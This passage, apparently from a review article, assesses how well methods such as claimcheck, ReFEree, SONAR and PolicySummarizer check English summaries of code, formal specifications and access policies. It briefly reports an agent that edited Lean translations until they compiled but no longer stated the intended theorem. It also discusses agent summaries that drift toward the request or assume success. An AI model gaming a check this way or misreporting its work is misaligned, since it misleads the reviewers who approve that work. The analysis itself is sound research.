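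When Twist and Zhang told the models that the code contained a bug, the range rose to 52–65%. This doesn't mean that the summaries became less faithful, because a summary that identifies the bug and explains the correct behaviour would help both a repairer and a reviewer. The experiment can't distinguish such a summary from one that silently corrects the code, so someone would have to read the summaries to tell which kind they are.

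*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) scores summaries of correct code by rebuilding the function from each summary. It runs the original and rebuilt functions on many generated inputs and reports the share on which their outputs match. To check the score, two of the researchers each chose the more correct summary in 100 pairs, and they agreed on 84. SONAR scored their choice higher in 96% of those 84 pairs, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged the summaries without running any code.

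This is a large advantage, especially since SONAR rebuilt the code with an older and weaker model. But the comparison may be unfair to the judges. A judge that gave both summaries the same score got no credit, so 51% isn't necessarily as bad as guessing. The researchers also dropped the pairs they disagreed on, which were probably the difficult ones.

A summary of a rule or policy can score highly and still get an important case wrong. Suppose a summary gets a discount wrong only for orders of exactly 1,000, and the test draws order values at random between 1 and 10,000. The rebuilt function will match the original on about 99.99% of inputs, yet a company with many orders of exactly 1,000 could lose a lot of money. To catch the error, the test needs to concentrate its inputs on such boundaries.

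Rebuilding code from its description can also be too strict a test. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) scores a description by the share of the original tests that the rebuilt code passes. The code typically fails for reasons such as a missing import or the exact wording of a message.

Khatib and colleagues decided against rebuilding the code for their mutation test. Their changes were often a single symbol, and a model that rewrites the whole function may itself introduce or remove a difference that small.

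### Turning a comment into tests

*Document testing*, a method from Kang and colleagues, checks the statements in a code comment directly. A model reads the comment and extracts testable claims in the form "when this happens, the method does that". It then writes three short tests for each claim, and a program runs them against the real code. Failed tests suggest that the comment is false.

The model receives the method's name and inputs, the class it belongs to and some example tests, which help it write tests that run. It does not receive the code inside the method. If it did, it might write tests that match the code instead of the comment, and those tests would pass even when the comment was wrong.

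In a successful case, a comment claimed that a method for looking up a value in a table returns `null` (no value) if it doesn't recognise the column. The model wrote a test that looked up a column called "UnknownCol". The method raised an error, so the test failed. From the result, a programmer can see which claim is wrong and what the code does instead.

Some tests fail for unrelated reasons, so a single failure isn't proof. Kang and colleagues combine the results with Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds that something is true. Let p be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and q the smaller chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p/q, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns this into a simple score:

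score = passes − w × failures

The weight w is the number of passes needed to cancel one failure. If p were 0.8 and q were 0.6, w would be about 2.4. In practice the score worked best when w was above 10. This makes sense because a single false statement makes a comment inaccurate, but a comment with one false statement and five true ones will still pass most of its tests.

The researchers tried the method on 141 comments by GPT-3 that they had confidently labelled as accurate or inaccurate. They left out comments that were wrong about something other than the code's behaviour, such as the programmer's intentions, because tests can't check those. Tests passed significantly more often for accurate comments. But for one accurate and one inaccurate comment picked at random, the score ranks the accurate one higher only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

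One possible cutoff would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and keep 72% of the accurate ones. Suppose 100 out of 300 comments are inaccurate, which is roughly GPT-3's error rate. The cutoff would leave 54 inaccurate comments and 144 accurate ones. The share of inaccurate comments would fall only from 33% to 27%, and 56 accurate comments would be lost.

Much of the noise comes from the tests. Nearly all the tests for one correct comment failed, including one that needed a data file that didn't exist. Another comment said only that a method was "deprecated", meaning that programmers should stop using it. The model wrote a test to check that calling the method had no effect, which the comment didn't say, and the test failed because the method still worked. Newer models would presumably write better tests, but Kang and colleagues tried only GPT-3.

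Better tests would not solve the problem of omissions. A test based on the over-specified account of the invoice rule would log in as an accountant who has passed the second check, open an invoice and pass. It would not reveal that auditors can open invoices too, unless the model included a check that everyone else is denied access.

### Scoring a summary without running the code

Running code takes effort, and some code won't run outside its project, so a score based only on reading would be convenient. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing methods on the same 141 comments:

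- Four methods check whether a comment and its code agree. Two of them, Deep-JIT and DocChecker, are models trained for this purpose. The other two simply ask GPT-3, with or without an instruction to reason step by step.
- Four methods measure similarity. BLEU and SentenceBERT compare the generated comment with the programmer's own, and CodeT5 and CodeBERT compare it with the code.
- The last method, CID, looks for wrong answers in a chatbot's replies to questions about software.

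None of the nine methods had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. The closest was GPT-3 with step-by-step reasoning, and chance alone would produce a relation that strong about one time in six. A sample of 141 could miss a weak relation, but a method with such a weak relation would be of little use to a reviewer. CodeBERT looked promising on GPT-3's comments but did worse than guessing on StarCoder's. GPT-3 could therefore help detect false comments by writing tests, even though it could not reliably recognise them when asked.

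BLEU fails because it measures only word overlap. "Returns the last element in the heap" shares six of its seven words with "returns the smallest element in the heap". A true summary in different words could score much lower.

Model judges have improved since GPT-3. The scorer from Bae and colleagues, ReFEree, asks a model judge about each sentence separately, and also shows it the definitions of other functions and variables that the code uses. For each sentence, the judge answers four questions, one for each main type of error that the researchers had found in ordinary summaries (names, data types, behaviour, and irrelevant or unsupported material). It gives 1 if it finds no error of that kind and 0 if it does. For a summary with n sentences, the score is

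score = (sum of all the answers) / (4 × n)

A score of 1 means the judge found no errors. In one example, a summary wrongly claimed that a function returns a list of the parts of a web address, and it contained other errors too. People rated this summary 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ReFEree gave it 0.55.

Bae and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of the 2,055 summaries in their test set, which contain deliberate errors. Each figure below is the average of three standard correlation measures, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-L is another word-overlap score, and G-Eval uses a language model to give each summary a single overall score.

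| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval, with the related definitions | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree, without the related definitions | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

BLEU is close to useless for Python. Model judges do far better, and ReFEree does best. ReFEree's lead over G-Eval shrinks to 0.041 for Python and 0.017 for Java when both see the related definitions, so judging each sentence separately adds only a little, though it also shows the reader which sentence is suspect.

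Even these correlations may overstate how well ReFEree works. The instructions for inserting errors listed the same four types that ReFEree looks for. Ordinary summaries also vary less in quality than ones with inserted errors, which usually lowers a correlation. The human ratings weren't fully independent of models either, because people started from a rating ChatGPT proposed and changed it if they disagreed. In a check, however, these ratings matched ones that people made from scratch 89.5% of the time and never differed from them by more than one point out of five.

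### What a correlation of 0.46 permits

ReFEree's Kendall's tau for Python, one of the three measures in the average, is 0.390. If we ignore ties, this means that when people rate one summary above another, ReFEree puts the two in the same order about 70% of the time. BLEU does so about 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

Getting 70% of pairs right is enough to compare large groups. A company choosing between two models could have each summarise a thousand functions and compare the average scores, since random errors would mostly cancel out. Systematic errors would still skew the comparison. ReFEree averages over sentences, so a model that pads its summaries with obvious true statements could score higher than one that makes fewer mistakes.

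The score is much less useful to someone with a single summary to read. Suppose one sentence in a five-sentence summary of the invoice rule states incorrectly that only accountants have access, and the rest is correct. If the judge marks that sentence down on one question, the summary scores 19 out of 20, or 0.95. Another summary describes access correctly but misspells a variable's name in three sentences, and scores 17 out of 20, or 0.85. The first summary scores higher even though it would lead the manager to approve access for auditors by mistake.

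A cutoff can't fix this, because the score gives every kind of error the same weight. Bae and colleagues found that wrong names affected human ratings less than wrong descriptions of behaviour did, and they tried different weights. But no single set of weights would suit both the finance manager and the data protection officer.

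## Translating formal specifications back into English

A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification on every possible input, but it has no access to the request behind the specification. This is why a program that always returns an empty list passes in the earlier sorting example. Adding a condition that the output contain exactly the items in the input would rule that program out. The verifier can't detect that this condition is missing, because the specification is still valid without it, but for a different task.

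Gaps like this are not rare. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark of verified programming tasks whose makers reviewed their own specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the original task.

*Back-translation* means translating a formal specification back into English so that a person or model can compare it with the original requirement. In most of the research, a model makes the comparison, so the results show how often a model detects a mismatch from the English. They provide little evidence about what a human reviewer would approve.

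### The remove_front example

In claimcheck, the tool from Amster and colleagues, one model describes the specification without seeing the requirement. A second model, the judge, then compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. If the two texts don't express the same guarantee, the judge identifies the difference. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them.

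In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The Dafny specification, for a method called `remove_front`, first says that the array must not be empty. It then states what must be true when the method returns:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Dafny counts positions from 0, and a slice stops just before its second number. If `a` contains 4, 7 and 9, its length is 3, so the slice is `a[0..2]`, which contains 4 and 7 and omits the 9 at the back. The correct slice, `a[1..]`, contains 7 and 9. A program that drops the last element would pass verification against this specification.

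The first model wrote that `c` contains the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, and added in brackets "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with a request to remove the front element and disputed the specification.

Readers could easily have missed the error, because many would take "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" to include both ends, which would be the whole array. Only the remark in brackets makes the error plain. The first model described the slice correctly even though the specification still contained the misleading name `remove_front`.

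### A test set with harmless rewrites

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. In 362, the specification is a Dafny contract for a short textbook program. In the rest, it is a problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, stated in one of three languages for computer-checked proofs (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq).

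The variants of one Dafny program show how the researchers made the pairs:

| What they changed | Requirement | What the specification guarantees | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swap two integers | Each variable ends with the other's starting value | Accept |
| The requirement | Assign the second integer to the first | The same | Dispute |
| The specification | Swap two integers | The same, but only if the first integer starts at 0 | Dispute |
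| The specification and the code | Swap two integers | Both variables keep their starting values | Dispute |
| The wording of the specification only | Swap two integers | The same, with two conditions joined by "and" | Accept |

The last row is one of 1,029 harmless rewrites, which make up about a third of the test set. The researchers made the faulty pairs by editing good ones, so without these rewrites a judge could score well by ignoring the requirement and accepting every specification that looked unedited. With the rewrites included, such a judge will wrongly dispute more than half of the sound pairs.

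A rewrite must preserve the meaning exactly, or its label will be wrong. For Dafny and Lean, the software proved each rewritten specification equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules that are valid for any statement, such as adding "and true" or a double negative.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts for claimcheck revealed the answer more directly because they included row names such as `abs__C1`, which recorded how the researchers had made each row. The prompt for the rival method did not include these names. The researchers removed the names and replaced all the results.

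### Fewer false alarms, but more missed faults in Lean

The main score is *macro recall*, the average of two percentages:

macro recall = (share of sound pairs accepted + share of faulty pairs disputed) / 2

A judge that accepts every pair is right on 100% of the sound pairs and 0% of the faulty ones, so it scores 50. The competing method is a *direct judge*, a single model call that takes the requirement and the specification together and returns yes or no.

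| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck scores 87.9 to 93.1, against 79.6 to 84.0 for the plain direct judge. Some of that gain comes from its prompt, which lists harmless rewrites and kinds of error to look for. Giving the direct judge the same list leaves a gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points for the two-step design. Letting claimcheck's judge see the specification as well makes it worse, mainly because it then disputes more of the sound pairs.

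Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms, but claimcheck still disputed between 4.8% and 21.6% of the sound original specifications, depending on the language. Those specifications would go back to their authors unnecessarily.

The figures for faulty pairs are less encouraging. In Dafny, claimcheck caught slightly more of the faults than the direct judge that had the list (94.5% against 92.3%), but it caught fewer in the other three languages. In Lean, it caught 88.4%, against 95.9% for the direct judge.

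Suppose a company checks 1,000 Lean specifications, of which 100 are faulty. At these rates, claimcheck would miss about 12 faulty ones and raise about 113 false alarms, while the direct judge would miss about 4 and raise about 266. Claimcheck has the higher macro recall, but the direct judge is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid wrongful approvals, as long as its false alarms don't lead people to ignore it.

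The detection rates for Isabelle and Rocq are weak evidence of how often subtle faults are caught, because the researchers created 92% of the faulty Isabelle pairs and 83% of the faulty Rocq pairs by simply negating the statement. They call negation the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch.

The benefit also depends on the judge. The researchers tried three other judges, using the version of claimcheck where the judge also sees the specification. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning turned off, scored 54.7 on Lean as a direct judge, barely better than accepting everything, and 82.2 with claimcheck. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 as a direct judge. With the list, it came within a point of its claimcheck score in every language.

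A team that wants an automatic check may gain more from a better judge than from back-translation, but a human reviewer who can't read the specification still needs the English translation.

### When the describing model has seen the request

The judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty specifications when the describing model could also see the requirement. Macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, so it doesn't reflect much of this change. In Dafny, claimcheck normally misses 5.5% of faulty specifications, so an increase of even 6.0 points would more than double the number of missed faults.

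The descriptions had probably drifted towards the request, even though the model's task was only to describe the specification.

A coding agent usually summarizes its work in the same session, with the request and its own plan still in view. The experiment suggests that such a summary will reveal fewer faults than a description by a model that has seen only the artifact. But Amster and colleagues did not test this case. Their describing model had not written the specifications, each specification was a single contract or theorem, and no person read the descriptions. An agent's summary might be worse than the descriptions in the experiment if the agent wrongly assumes that its work succeeded. It might also be better, because an agent can run tests and mention the ones that failed.

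An easy precaution is to have a model describe the artifact in a new session, without the request or the earlier conversation. But without the request, the model can't determine which details the reviewer cares about. For example, a description of the invoice rule for the data protection officer should mention that people can download the archive, but one for the finance manager doesn't need to. It may be possible to tell the model who the reader is without revealing the request, but none of these studies tested this.

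Names in the artifact can also reveal the request. For Clover, Sun and colleagues renamed the method `foo` before having GPT-4 rebuild the program from its specification.

### A contrary result on exam problems

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two approaches and found the opposite. It used problems from China's college entrance exam that models had translated into Lean, and people had labeled each translation as right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was the model used in every role.

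| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, then a comparison of the two English texts | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| LeanScorer, which rates each condition and conclusion separately | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted translations that are right, *recall* is the share of right translations that the method accepts, and F1 combines the two. (One sentence in the paper implies that recall refers to catching faulty translations instead. That doesn't fit its later discussion of false positives.)

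F1 doesn't directly count correct rejections of wrong translations, so it can be misleading about approvals. For every 100 correct translations in the sample, the direct judge accepted all 100 and about 37 wrong ones. Back-translation accepted 50 correct ones and about 4 wrong ones, so a reviewer who relied on it would have lost half of the correct translations but approved far fewer wrong ones.

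The choice of score may therefore explain much of the conflict with claimcheck. Yu and colleagues kept "some" wrong translations in their sample but don't say how many. If they kept fewer than about 66 wrong translations for every 100 right ones, back-translation would have had the higher macro recall.

Other differences probably matter too. The exam problems often have many conditions, and a strict comparison will reject a good translation if its description drops or rewords any of them. claimcheck's prompts listed differences the judge should ignore. Models made the errors in Mathesis by accident, while researchers planted the ones in the claimcheck test set.

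The results in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) look more like those of Mathesis. Clark and Katz tested small models on 2,000 long English sentences paired with logical formulas, and half of the formulas contained one planted error. The best model at judging the pairs directly, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. But most methods based on back-translation were too strict. One, which translated each formula into English and then back into a formula, accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas.

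With shorter sentences, that last method had the opposite problem. On one set, it accepted 90.3% of correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of faulty ones. It compares the final formula with the first one and never with the requirement, so a wrong formula passes if the model describes it accurately and then rebuilds it accurately.

### Errors that survive the round trip

Even when the English description is compared with the original requirement, a mistake in translating the specification back into English can cancel a mistake in writing it. Suppose someone asks for a copy of an array, and a model writes `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]` because it wrongly treats Dafny slices as including their end index. If the describing model makes the same mistake, it will write "`c` contains every element of `a`", which matches the request even though the specification drops the last element.

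Using different models to translate the English into a formal specification and back should help if the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Clark and Katz warn that back-translation can preserve a systematic error in this way.

One English sentence can also fit two formulas. Clark and Katz use the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. A model could describe either formula with that sentence, and the description would match a request in the same words even if the person meant the other formula. This ambiguity is common. Clark and Katz cite reviews of existing collections in which people found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of the sentences.

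Ordinary words can hide technical differences as well. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates English statements about Java code into checks that a computer can run. A model describes each candidate check in English, and a judge then tries to match every clause of the description to the original statement, and vice versa. One statement is that after someone inserts an element at a valid position in a list, that position holds the inserted element.

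Monty correctly gave a low score, 0.525 out of 1, to a candidate that left out insertion at the end of the list. But it gave 1.0 to a candidate that crashes when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. The description used the word "equals" to compare the element at that position with the inserted one, which naturally describes both the safe check and the one that crashes. The crash came to light only because Monty also runs each candidate on automatically generated inputs. Using the scores and these tests together raised the precision of Qwen2.5-Coder's translations from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks.

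Finally, the judge may overlook a difference that is visible in the text. Clover, the forerunner of claimcheck, had GPT-4 write a new description from the specification alone and then compare it with the original. All 60 correct programs passed this check. But GPT-4 often failed to notice when one description omitted or added something, unless the two contradicted each other.

Clover's results also show that repeated attempts let more faulty specifications pass. In each run, GPT-4 wrote three descriptions, and the specification passed if any of them matched. A single run caught 24 of 60 specifications that the researchers had weakened. When they allowed ten runs and accepted a match in any of them, the check caught only 13. A reviewer who keeps asking for new summaries until one sounds right has the same problem, because each new summary is another chance to get one that just repeats the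 request.

Sun and colleagues had more success translating English into formal specifications. GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the English description, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the existing one. This check caught all 60 weakened specifications, even with ten runs. In a single run, it also rejected 9 of the 60 correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny.

Clover accepted a program only if it passed six checks, and it accepted none of the faulty programs in its test set. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check ran once and 52 when each ran ten times. It also rejected 9 of 33 programs from another collection with no planted errors, and 6 of those 9 had real errors. In five, the description contradicted the conditions on the input, and in the sixth, the specification was too weak.

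### How well model judges match people

The labels in the claimcheck test set come mostly from how the researchers built it, so they don't show how its judge compares with human readers. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) compared direct judges with human readers. They had models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

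Compiling is a weak test of whether a translation preserves meaning. An agent that could revise its work using Lean's error messages produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. In some cases the agent had changed the Lean text until it compiled but no longer stated the intended theorem.

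On a random sample of another system's translations, the method agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (91.5%). Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in 75.9% to 91.1% of cases, so the method could hardly have done much better. The majority confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections, so this method, like claimcheck, produces a fair number of false alarms.

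False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as the translations improve. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled. A later review found only 4 real translation errors among them, though the true number could be somewhat higher because the reviewers were models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself. A reviewer who gets 50 false alarms for every 4 real errors has good reason to stop reading the alarms closely, even though the 4 errors still matter.

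Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted as a judge across all the systems, a second judge, Gemini, accepted 1,309. Zhang and colleagues caution that this agreement is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same errors.

### Asking the user about temporal logic

Some tools leave the comparison to the person who made the request. Most of them are for temporal logic, where a small mistake in a formula can completely change when something must happen.

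In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), Ye and Yin give the example of a projector blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A small model wrote a formula that only required the blind to be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The plain-English back-translation let the user catch this without reading any logic. The user replied that the blind must stay closed throughout, and the model's second formula was right.

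Ye and Yin tested on 400 cases whether back-translation leads to correct verdicts. A method in which three models used the back-translated text agreed with experts 99.5% of the time, compared with 92.8% and 94.4% for two direct judges. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each direct judge was a single model. Experts also reviewed 634 formulas that the automatic version had accepted and found 629 correct.

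They then ran 280 sessions with real users, who read the back-translation and either accepted it or asked for a change. In 202 sessions the user accepted a formula within ten rounds. Acceptance ranged from 7.5% of sessions with the smallest model to 100% with one of the larger ones. Most of this research doesn't include approval decisions like these. However, Ye and Yin report only how often users accepted a formula, not how often the accepted formula was wrong.

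In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) present a tool that shows the user which piece of a formula came from which words. Given "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool produced a formula that required both a and b to hold at all times. Correcting the piece for "b holds as well" to "then b" fixed the whole formula.

Five experts wrote 36 difficult sentences to test the tool. It translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and 31 after corrections. The researchers made these corrections themselves, knowing what each sentence meant, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. Users also have to read fragments of logic.

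*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula. It also discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. A model that writes such an explanation is given the requirement, so its explanation could repeat the request, as claimcheck's descriptions did. A program that draws a timeline from the formula alone avoids this problem.

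A person can also judge an example instead of a description. One of the sentences given to nl2spec was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b must hold at the same step as a or at the next one, but the tool's formula required b to hold exactly two steps later. That formula could reasonably be described as "b holds in two steps", which a busy reader could easily mistake for the original request. Suppose instead that the user sees a sequence in which a happens only at step 1 and b only at step 2. The expert's formula allows this sequence and the tool's formula forbids it, so the user only has to say whether it is acceptable.

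Researchers call such a sequence a *distinguishing trace*. Amster and colleagues describe a tool, ARTEMIS, that shows these traces to users. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) finds them by converting the competing formulas into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events, and checking where their results differ. Monty does something similar for Java, using a specific input instead of a sequence. Monty's tests replaced the user with a program that had the right answer, so the results don't show how often people would choose correctly.

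These questions avoid vague English, but they can only separate the candidates that a model has proposed. If every candidate let the projector blind close for a single instant, no trace that told them apart would reveal the mistake.

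## Summaries of access policies, statutes and configurations

Software must find an example on which two formal texts disagree before it can show one to a user, and for ordinary code no method can do this in every case. Access policies are simpler because they consist of conditions on who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource. Software can usually compute exactly which requests a policy permits, so researchers can compare a description with an exact answer instead of an expert's reading. Most studies in this section measure errors in the text. One also had people review policies but did not ask them to approve or refuse anything.

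### How a solver compares two policies

A *solver* is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. To compare two policies, software turns each into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It then uses the solver to check whether each policy allows any request that the other refuses.

Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants developers to be able to read project files. The policy should cover `project-data/*`, where the asterisk stands for any text, but a model might write `project-*`. A solver can search for requests that one version allows and the other refuses. It could return "read `project-payroll/salaries.csv`", which only the model's version allows. It would also prove that the intended version allows nothing that the model's version refuses, because every name that starts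 with `project-data/` also starts with `project-`. The model's version is therefore strictly more permissive. The policies would be equivalent if the solver found no such request in either direction, and if it found one in both, each policy would allow something the other refuses.

A reviewer would probably approve either version because "Developers may read project files" is a natural description of both, but the payroll request is much harder to misread.

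However, a solver can't process English sentences. To check descriptions with a solver, researchers have tried both translating them back into policies and writing them in a formal language from the start.

### Explaining a policy and rebuilding it

Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 policies for Amazon's cloud service and then, in a new session, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The policies were 41 from user forums and altered copies of them. The researchers used a solver-style comparison to check whether each rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original. Most models that reason before answering succeeded 86.4% to 93.7% of the time, while non-reasoning models succeeded 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. Claude, also a reasoning model, apparently succeeded 36.0% of the time.

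The models also explained the rebuilt policies, and the researchers scored how similar these explanations were to those of the original policies. The reasoning models, including Claude, all scored between 90.7% and 96.0%. Two explanations can therefore look almost the same even when the policies they describe differ.

A high rebuilding rate doesn't show that a model understands what a policy permits. Given a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, the reasoning models predicted the right outcome only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason is that a statement-by-statement explanation can be enough to rebuild a policy, even if it doesn't work out the statements' combined effect. In one example from the paper, one statement in a musician's policy lets anyone download any file, and another refuses everything except certain songs and lyrics.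 "The first statement lets everyone download all files" is accurate, but a reader who stops there will think the policy allows far more than it does.

Looser descriptions of a policy lose more of its meaning. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), an engineer wrote a general English description of each of 47 policies, and GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description. In most cases the new policy and the original each allowed requests that the other refused. GPT-4 did much better when the engineer used a rigid format, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`. Models newer than GPT-4 would still have to guess whatever the description left out.

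### Summaries computed from the policy

PolicySummarizer, the tool from Vatsa and colleagues, produces a description formal enough for software to check. It first computes an exact pattern that matches the name of every file the policy makes available. For the musician's policy, this pattern is over 4,000 characters long. Claude Sonnet 4 shortens it to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, and the software counts how many names the two patterns share. If the overlap is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the long pattern instead.

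The researchers tested 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and kept the best of five attempts at each. The short pattern matched the exact one for 689 policies (92%) and had almost nothing in common with it for 34. The average similarity of 0.93 therefore reflects many perfect summaries and a few useless ones. PolicySummarizer can catch the useless ones because it checks each summary against the policy, and the researchers recommend requiring a perfect match for high-stakes reviews.

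The summaries cover only resource names, so a summary of the invoice rule would show which invoices people can read, but not that auditors are among those who can read them. It would also be a pattern rather than an English sentence, so the finance manager would need help understanding it.

In the user study, 41 software engineers and graduate students reviewed policies first in raw form and then with the tool. One policy contained several narrow permissions and a broad one that gave access to all the company's storage. Only 25 listed everything it allowed when they read the raw policy, but all 41 did so with the tool. The 16 who missed something might well have approved the policy, although the study didn't measure this.

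A second task used two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. From the raw text, only 18 people correctly answered that the change added no access, and 16 that it removed none. With the tool, those numbers rose to 39 and 38. Mistakes on this task are false alarms that would lead people to reject a harmless change. Everyone saw the raw policies first, and the researchers estimated that practice could explain about half of the improvement. The tool's summaries described these policies correctly, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

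### What a model's score is worth

*Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, a tool that explains access rules to managers in ordinary English. LANTERN infers the rules from records of who used what, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns them into a report. To measure accuracy, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the report with the rules and score how well it captured each one.

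| Rules in the set | Average score | Rules scored 100% | Rules scored 95–99% | Rules scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.0% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 96.0% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 99.1% | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 22 | 99.8% | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 | 99.0% | 26 | 3 | 0 |

(The last row isn't quite consistent, because those 29 scores would average at least 99.5%.)

All five reports described at least one rule imperfectly, despite high averages. In the smallest set, two rules scored 100%, so the third must have scored 70%. The worst rule in the set of 8 scored about 70% by the same arithmetic. A similar mistake in a set of 29 rules would lower the average by only about one point, but could expose just as much data.

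The low score in the smallest set came from a report that merged two overlapping rules. Merging rules can easily make a policy look more permissive than it is. Suppose finance managers may read reports and edit budgets. If a summary merges these into "finance managers may read and edit reports and budgets", it adds a permission to edit reports that the policy doesn't grant. A reviewer might then reject a correct policy or, if the managers were supposed to edit reports, approve a policy that doesn't let them do so.

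Kumar and colleagues used a different model, not Gemini, to judge Gemini's reports, but neither a person nor a solver checked the scores. The judge scored one rule at a time, so it may not have penalised a sentence in the report that matched no rule. Such sentences are likely because the prompt includes an instruction to end with the policy's business impact, which isn't in the rules. The scores are a reasonable way to find rules that need another look, but they are weak evidence that a manager could safely approve a policy from the report.

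### Checking rules extracted from English

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* uses a model to turn sentences from requirements documents into formal access rules. A program then writes each rule back in English from a fixed template, and a model judge decides whether the source sentence states that rule. Because no model writes the English, the paraphrase can't drift towards the source sentence, as claimcheck's descriptions did when the model was given the requirement.

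The researchers marked the output for 31 of 714 sentences as wrong. The full check, which also includes a few simple tests, sent 75 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of those 31. Another 24 of the flagged sentences had minor problems and 25 had none, so a third of the flags were false alarms.

In 18 of the 31 errors, the model missed a permission or duty stated in the sentence and recorded only that one thing was part of another, such as a list belonging to a system. Back-translation can't help in these cases because there is no rule to paraphrase. The check found 17 of the 18, mainly because simple tests flag sentences that contain wording such as "must" or "is presented with" but produced no permission or duty. A person who reads only a summary of the extracted rules would need a similar aid.

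Dropped conditions were harder to catch. They made up only 4 of the 31 errors, but the check missed 3 of them. A judge can easily accept that "students may register until Friday" states that "students may register", even though the shorter rule lets students register at any time.

The researchers also planted 650 errors in existing rules, and the judge found 94.6% of them:

| Planted error | Found |
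|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 100% |
| Wrong response to an event | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 95.0% |
| Resource too broad | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 86.7% |

None of these errors is a dropped condition, so the 94.6% doesn't cover the kind of error the check most often missed in practice. The judge also flagged 2.3% of the unchanged permissions.

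A faithful paraphrase of the extracted rule may still misdescribe what the system enforces. The software that enforces these policies cannot check conditions, and 98 of the 715 permissions have one. In the ordinary version of the exported policy, those permissions apply at all times. For example, "students may register until Friday" would accurately describe the extracted rule but not the enforced file. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions so that another program can check them. With either version, the reviewer needs a description of the final file.

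### Translating statutes there and back

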